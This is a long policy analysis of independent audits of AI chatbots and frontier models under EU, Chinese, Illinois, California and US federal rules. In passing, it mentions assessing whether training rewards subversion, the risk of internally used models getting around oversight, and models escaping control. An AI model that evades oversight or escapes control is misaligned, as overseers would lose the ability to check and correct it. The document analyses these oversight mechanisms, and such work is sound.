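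OpenAI has done better on editorial independence. Transluce has editorial control of its report, apart from the redactions and the ban on results about internal-only models. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. An assessor might still struggle to prove why OpenAI wanted a passage removed.

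The dispute grew sharper in December. EconoTimes reported on the 4th that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If OpenAI holds to that, Apollo could make some progress on whether training rewards subversion, but would have little basis for answering its question about internal use. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach any definitive result. OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with staff support and computing power.

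Apollo could make this complaint because it had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders heard about the narrow scope less than three weeks into a four-month pilot.

Amodei and Altman made their pledges only for their own companies. Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, did sign the White House accord, which promises an outside auditor. Google and Meta also took part in METR's spring pilot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is very supportive of embedded evaluation.

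## What European and Chinese law requires

Apart from the public tests, every assessment described so far needed the company's consent, and the company could set the terms. In the European Union, OpenAI will soon have to submit at least part of ChatGPT to an independent audit every year. The EU's AI Act is weaker on independent audits, and China's pre-release checks let a developer test its own chatbot.

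### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on illegal content and other harms online. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the act's list of very large online search engines (VLOSEs). It was the first AI chatbot on the list, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). The threshold for listing is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT search over the six months to 31 March, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures count only the search features. The Commission publishes companies' user counts without endorsing their methods, according to PPC Land (2026), but ChatGPT is so far above the threshold that the choice of method hardly matters.

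It was harder to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that a search engine under the DSA lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says ChatGPT qualifies as a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI did not contest this. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the legal scholar Mast (2026) calls the classification defensible and expects other chatbots with similar search functions to be classified the same way once they have enough users.

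The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform, the category for social media and marketplaces. But platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, whereas a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests that OpenAI might have welcomed that protection.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, a deadline the Commission gives as January 2027 and PPC Land as the end of December 2026. A breach can cost up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

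It is still unclear whether these duties apply to the whole chatbot. Stan, relaying a report by Politico, writes that the DSA should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. According to Tech Policy Press, Joan Barata had already argued before the designation that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search.

The main argument for broader coverage relies on the wording of the DSA, which requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could be such a system. They also give a reason for doubt, which is that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. The designation decision might settle the question, but the Commission had not published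 it in early September, when Mast commented.

A strict separation would be hard to apply. ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, so one conversation can move in and out of the covered part several times. A strict separation would also leave out some of the most important conversations. A distressed teenager may talk to ChatGPT without triggering a search, yet the Commission lists risks to minors and mental well-being among those OpenAI must assess. The broader reading fits the purpose of the law better, although a court may have to decide.

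### How the audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large services to undergo an independent audit "at their own expense and at least once a year", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. OpenAI chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must be independent and competent, and its fee can't depend on the result. It must not have sold OpenAI related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

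Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), non-audit services include tests of content moderation that outsiders carry out for the company's internal purposes. An AI evaluator that tests ChatGPT's safeguards for OpenAI might therefore have to wait before auditing them. The company's financial auditor is still eligible, and several organisations can share the work, so an accounting firm could bring in AI specialists.

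OpenAI and the auditor first sign an agreement that lists every duty to be checked, which the auditor later attaches to the report. Before the checks begin, OpenAI gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, its benchmarks for compliance, and information about who makes decisions. The auditor then estimates the risk that the service breaks the rules, the risk that OpenAI's controls miss an error, and the risk that the auditor misses it too. These estimates determine how much evidence the auditor needs.

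The audit covers all the duties in the DSA's chapter on due diligence, plus any codes of conduct the company has joined. For ChatGPT, the most important questions are whether OpenAI has diligently identified the risks its service poses to society and whether its countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The auditor must also apply rules that legislators wrote for other products. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) gives the example of the duty to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Users can switch off ChatGPT's memory, but it still tailors its answers to what they reveal about their health or politics within a single conversation, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT would comply.

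The auditor is legally entitled to better access than most of the invited assessors had. OpenAI must provide all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and give the auditor access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. The auditor chooses its own samples, which must be representative and take account of changes to the service and of groups such as minors. It could therefore ask for a random sample of real conversations about self-harm, which outsiders who test the public product can't get.

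The criteria are a weaker point, because the auditor has to base them on the company's own benchmarks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's benchmark were for ChatGPT to direct 70% of users in crisis to help, and the auditor measured 72% but thought the benchmark too low. The regulation would point the auditor towards a conclusion of "positive with comments". Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* confirms that the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors should substitute their own criteria. Auditors still have some room to disagree, because they must separately judge whether the countermeasures are effective.

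Auditors must test the company's internal controls, but they need to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or think it necessary. The regulation specifically mentions chat functions built on large language models, for which auditors should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests based on that assessment. A cautious auditor could run thousands of conversations with ChatGPT, while another might mostly read documents about how OpenAI tests it.

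For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **positive**, if the company complied;
- **positive with comments**, if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion;
- **negative**, if it did not comply.

The auditor needs a "high but not absolute" level of assurance for any of these, and must explain why if it can't reach that level. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion could mean that ChatGPT endangers children or that its archive of advertisements is incomplete. Readers have to look at the individual conclusions to find out why.

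If the opinion is anything less than positive, the auditor recommends specific measures. OpenAI then has one month to adopt an implementation report that explains what it will do or justifies not following a recommendation. The Commission can use a negative opinion as evidence, but the opinion alone doesn't lead to a fine.

OpenAI must publish both reports but may remove confidential information from the public versions. Under Article 42, the Commission and the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, still receive the complete text and the reasons for each removal. This is a clear improvement on METR's assessment of Anthropic, because Anthropic withheld the full text from a parliamentary committee.

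### When the first audit is due

The DSA's duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company, according to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, and the first risk assessment is due by then. For a service without a previous audit, the audit regulation starts the audited period on the same date. The auditor must complete the report within a year of that start, and the company must publish it within three months of receiving it. If OpenAI received its notification on 31 August 2026, these are the latest possible dates:

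| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply and audited period begins | Four months after notification | 31 December 2026 |
| Auditor completes the report | One year after the audited period begins | 31 December 2027 |
| OpenAI adopts an implementation report, if needed | One month after receiving the recommendations | 31 January 2028 |
| OpenAI publishes the reports | Three months after receiving the audit report | 31 March 2028 |

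The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023. Their first audit reports came out about 19 months later, at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

OpenAI could publish sooner, but the law allows it to wait until the end of March 2028. The same deadline applies to publishing its risk assessment, so the public may not see the first one until 15 months after OpenAI completes it. OpenAI updates its models so often that it will have replaced the version of ChatGPT described in the assessment long before then. Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI must also assess risks before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These extra assessments help the Commission more than users, who would still have to wait for publication.

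The Commission can act against a platform without waiting for an audit report. It designated the shopping platform Temu on 31 May 2024, so by the same calculation Temu's first audit report was due at the end of September 2025. The Commission had already issued preliminary findings against Temu in July 2025. It fined the company €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, but not until May 2026, nearly two years after designation.

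### What earlier audits have shown

The DSA audits for 2024/2025 covered 21 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. Large accounting firms do much of this work. EY, which audits Alphabet's accounts, also audited Google's services in the first round of DSA audits. Smaller specialists also took part in that round. The AI governance company Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, and the consultancy FTI audited X.

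The DSA Observatory, which read most of the first round of reports, found that some disclosed the benchmarks companies use to judge their own compliance. Outsiders can now argue about whether those benchmarks are strict enough.

But the Observatory found five structural shortcomings that severely limited the reports' usefulness. Some audits had gaps it considered illegitimate. Auditors also seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to meaningfully assess risks to society, especially those from recommender systems, which choose what users see.

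This criticism concerns the first round, and auditors may have improved since, but their incentives haven't changed much. An auditor who interprets the law strictly could still lose the client next year. The work also requires judgement. An accountant can easily check whether a company published a report on time, but it is much harder to decide whether a platform does enough to protect teenagers' mental health when the law sets no number and the company has supplied the benchmark. Even more will depend on the auditor's judgement with ChatGPT, because no chatbot has been through such an audit before.

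The DSA's other tools may help uncover some of the problems that auditors miss. Zornetta (2026) describes audits as one of several layers of transparency in the DSA. Another gives vetted researchers a legal route to request a company's data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. From 2027, researchers should be able to make similar requests to OpenAI.

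Some chatbots, such as Grok in X and Copilot in Bing, were already part of designated services before ChatGPT was designated. According to Agence Europe, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that the DSA could cover AI models integrated into a designated service. Auditors could therefore examine these chatbots, and the regulation's passage on chat functions provides for this. But first-round auditors were reluctant to assess even recommender systems, which are central to social media, so a thorough test of a newer chat function seems unlikely. The Commission opened its own investigation into Grok in January 2026.

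### The AI Act and its code of practice

Mast suggests that the AI Act should address risks in the model and the DSA should cover the service as people use it. The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which the flagship models behind the major chatbots very probably exceed. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find, but developers can do all of this with their own staff.

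The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks for more. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. It must give them adequate access, information and time. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. This might apply to a slightly updated version of an existing model.
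2. The company searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception could cover many releases, because developers often update their models in small steps. The second may be reasonable, because few organisations can do this work and a strict rule might lead companies to hire unqualified ones. SecureBio's and Apollo's tests of OpenAI's models are the kind of work the code calls for. These are evaluations, however, and the code doesn't require anyone to sign an opinion on whether the company as a whole has kept its commitments.

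Under the code, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour researchers had been requesting since 2024.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first signatories in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, and the makers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were not on the initial list. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can try to show its compliance in another way, potentially without an outside evaluator.

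The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. The experts would not need the company's invitation, and the company would not choose them, so in that respect they would be more independent than a DSA auditor. But the Commission may use this power only if the information it has received is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks, so the power does not provide for regular audits.

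### Why chatbots rarely need outside certification

The AI Act requires some high-risk AI systems to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an accredited outside body, called a notified body, checks the system before it goes on sale. A system's risk category depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device can be high-risk, as can software for ranking job applicants. A chatbot offered for general conversation normally isn't, even if some people ask it for medical advice.

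Even most high-risk systems do not need an outside assessor. For uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies. Outside assessment is mostly limited to certain biometric systems and to products that already needed it under other EU safety laws.

A business that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool can become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to assess that tool, but OpenAI would not have to put the ordinary ChatGPT through the same procedure as a result. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For general chatbots, the Act mainly requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

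### China's assessment before release

China checks chatbots earlier than the EU does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers general chatbots such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. By the end of 2024, 302 services had filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

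A technical standard from February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, listed 31 risks for the assessment to cover, in five groups. The first group was violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the country's image. The others were discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

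The company checks both its training data and the chatbot's answers. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. To test the answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, then draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything.

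These thresholds are lenient compared with the failure rates that matter for severe harms. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would only show that the failure rate on such questions is probably below 0.3%. The test is better suited to checking whether a company has built working filters than to ruling out rare disasters.

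The standard allows the company to do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The company then submits the results to its provincial internet regulator, along with documents such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can test the chatbot themselves before accepting the filing. The authorities publish the name of each approved service, the company behind it and the date, but they don't publish scores or a list of failures.

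China's system has three features that the European ones lack. The criteria are the same for every company, a chatbot that does not pass cannot legally launch to the public, and officials are independent of the developer in the sense that it neither picks nor pays them. But these officials enforce the government's political limits, so their approval is weak evidence that a chatbot is honest on subjects the government censors.

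The assessment does not count as an independent audit, because the developer may do most of the testing and the officials who check its work don't publish a reasoned conclusion. A refusal still has more immediate consequences than a negative opinion under the DSA. The public can look up whether Kimi has completed its filing, but not how it responded to questions about self-harm.

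## What American states and Washington require

Illinois has gone further than the other American states. From 2028, it will make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement missing from similar laws in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. A bill in Congress would require more than Illinois does, but it would also override the Illinois law.

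### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets two thresholds for that requirement. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

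OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta very probably meet both thresholds. xAI probably does too, because SpaceX's revenue counts towards its total. Microsoft and Alibaba have far more revenue than the law requires, but outsiders can't tell as easily whether either has trained a large enough model. The same is true of DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose revenue is also less clear. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would not need an audit, even if millions of teenagers used its chatbot.

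### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires a large developer to:

- publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved;
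- send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The ban on misleading statements could prove the most useful of these for an auditor, who would have to compare a company's public statements with its records. METR did this with Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's research. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

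The company writes the framework itself. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, protects model weights and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. But the act sets no limit on acceptable risk. If Google promised in its framework to run a test for biological weapons before every release and staff skipped it once, the auditor should report that. But if Google set its danger threshold so high that no model could plausibly reach it, the auditor could still conclude that the company had complied. The DSA has a similar weakness, but its auditors must at least judge whether a company's countermeasures are effective.

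The audit also has little to do with the quality of a chatbot's answers. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date or encourages a teenager's eating disorder.

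### Independence, publication and penalties

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't mention other services the auditor has sold to the company or limit how many years the same auditor can stay, both of which the DSA restricts.

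The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may ban note-taking and copying. Those limits are understandable for secrets such as training methods, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

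In the final report, the auditor must:

- say whether the company has substantially complied;
- describe and explain any material deviations, with recommendations;
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- set out the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- list the people involved and explain how the auditor handled conflicts of interest.

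The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

Even if the attorney general asks for the report, the act guarantees only a redacted copy. This is a serious gap because Illinois officials would have to rely on the company's justification for each redaction, while the European Commission will see ChatGPT's DSA audit in full.

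The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework, so an auditor's finding could lead to a penalty. But these amounts are small for companies of this size. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the penalty for skipping a first audit could be no more than the cost of a moderate-assurance audit. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for a later violation are probably better reasons to comply.

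The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company must retain an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The first reports could therefore appear in 2028, or in 2029 if a company hires its auditor late in 2028.

### Laws that build the profession

Most of Illinois's law follows a template of definitions, thresholds and duties that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) traces to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither requires an independent auditor to check whether they follow it. The framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks,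 but a test lasting a few days would probably be enough to meet that requirement.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required an annual audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 9 September 2026 he signed two laws that deal with the auditors instead.

The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an applicant must submit, which criteria it must meet, and when the state can suspend or end its designation. The agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates.

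The agency must also convene working groups on standards, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Including engineers makes sense because they know where a test is easy to game. Their employers would benefit from lenient standards, though rivals may be quick to object to a rule that favours one of them.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. If the agency accepts very different ones, two designated IVOs could examine the same chatbot and reach conclusions that readers can't compare. Under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which may limit these differences. IVOs will submit annual reports, starting at least 12 months after designation, but these cover their methods, governance and funding, and need not include audit results.

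SB 813 doesn't require any AI company to hire an IVO. A company might still hire one because an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from the company's AI. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework takes effect on 1 January.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Virginia's HB 797 is also about IVOs, but it only directs state officials to evaluate the subject, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

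These laws could help Illinois, whose act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any that were written for frontier AI. But California's criteria are due the same day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so the first auditors in Illinois may start work with little guidance from California.

### Companion chatbots and children

California treats the risks to children separately from catastrophic risks. SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. Operators must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, they must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. An early version required regular third-party audits, but legislators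 removed that requirement before passing the bill. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is also aimed at companion chatbots.

SB 813 defines an AI audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, so audits can cover more than catastrophic risks. An operator could hire an IVO to check whether its chatbot refers suicidal users to help, though SB 813 itself doesn't require this. That check would take very different expertise from assessing whether a chatbot could help with biological weapons.

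### Washington's voluntary measures

President Trump's administration started with government testing. An executive order from June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window in which companies can give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

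The White House had finished a framework for these tests, which cover models' hacking capabilities, by its 1 August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

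Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, since attackers and the companies themselves could exploit them. But that reason doesn't apply to basic facts such as which models the government tests and what happens when one does badly. Without those facts, the public can't use the framework to compare companies.

The White House accord of 29 September went further on paper by promising outside auditors. The other three of its four layers of control are inside the company:

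- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

This structure resembles the one listed companies use for their accounts. But the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it, and none of the four layers requires the auditor to publish anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, Mascellino reports. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

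Those involved disagree about whether the accord is enough. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The first real test is the companies' December promise to hire an auditor by the end of the month.

### The federal testing centre

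The government's testers have become less independent, at least informally. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which examined ChatGPT Agent in 2025, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

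On 8 November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

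A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems, and closer supervision might solve them. This isn't evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But the White House also wants American companies to win the AI race, so a favourable result from testers who answer to it would be less convincing. Unless the centre publishes its work, outsiders can't check whether they are right to be suspicious.

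### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal for compulsory audits is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June.

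The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to undergo an annual outside audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The table draws on the bill and the Illinois act.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $50 million in three years | Over $5 billion in three years |
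| Spending on AI development | No threshold | At least $1 billion in three years | At least $10 billion in three years |
| Question for the assessor | Did the company comply with section 10, including its own framework? | Did the company comply with its own framework? | Does the company reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Company must hire an assessor | From 1 January 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence to an IVO with capacity |
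| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

All three columns apply only to companies above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The start dates are the latest possible for companies that already qualify when the duty begins.

The biggest improvement on Illinois's approach is that an IVO could not approve a weak framework just because the company had followed it. The federal government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. IVOs would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit them first.

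The bill's standard for "enough" is difficult to apply, however. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of 10 lives. If the IVO expects the model to save 1,000 lives by speeding up medical research, the model passes easily, even if a cheap safeguard could have removed most of the risk. Two competent IVOs could also reach very different estimates of the risk and the benefits.

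The bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, which a DSA auditor who fears losing a client may lack. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the AI industry.

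An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. Penalties for violations would reach up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the June draft, by contrast, relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over releases.

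But the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs, would be a political appointee chosen by the Secretary. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but does much less to protect their licences from political pressure, which is a real concern after the reports about CAISSI.

### Whether federal law should override the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing on AI developers their own rules about transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI and protect minors, so California's rules on companion chatbots should stay in force.

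Supporters argue for a single national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This makes sense for audits of a whole company, because OpenAI doesn't train a separate model for each state. If ten states required slightly different audits, the few qualified auditors would spend much of their time repeating work. A federal regulator could also draw on classified information that states don't have about weapons and cyberattacks.

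The predicted patchwork of state laws has mostly not appeared so far, since the three main laws follow the same template and only Illinois requires an audit. The Illinois act also has a way to avoid duplication without federal preemption (Congress overriding state law). The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law whose requirements, including independent audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter, and a company can then comply with the Illinois act by following the federal law. If other states copied this clause, Congress could set a national standard and leave state laws in place as a backup.

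Opponents of preemption say states acted because Washington didn't. At the signing, Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. McNerney called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Both are Democrats, but some Republicans also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" when the June draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

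Two details of the bill strengthen their case. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them, so the number of companies under scrutiny could shrink while states were barred from filling the gap. Preemption could also delay the first audits. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, companies would have until 1 July 2028 to hire an auditor, six months later than under the Illinois law it would replace.

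The trade is still attractive if the federal system works as written, because a licensed IVO would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, while an Illinois auditor would mostly judge whether the company had followed its own rules. It would be a poor trade if Congress kept the preemption but dropped the IVOs, or if the Commerce Department were slow to license any. Congress could reduce the risk from slow licensing by letting state audit laws apply until the first federal assessments are complete.

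### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress on 3 January unless both houses pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democratic leaders will then decide which AI bills reach a vote. A bill that overrides state laws without requiring audits now looks much less likely to pass.

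Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature. Trump wants federal law to override state laws. His administration's legislative proposal would preempt state AI laws and avoid new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER Act includes preemption, but also a licensing system that he may not want. A compromise is possible, but either side could decide it prefers no law.

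A stalemate would leave the Illinois deadline in place unless a court blocks the law. That could happen, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

The new majority will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects it to do both on AI. From January, Democratic committee chairs could demand documents that companies have kept from the public, such as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

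## Who would do the audits, and against which standards

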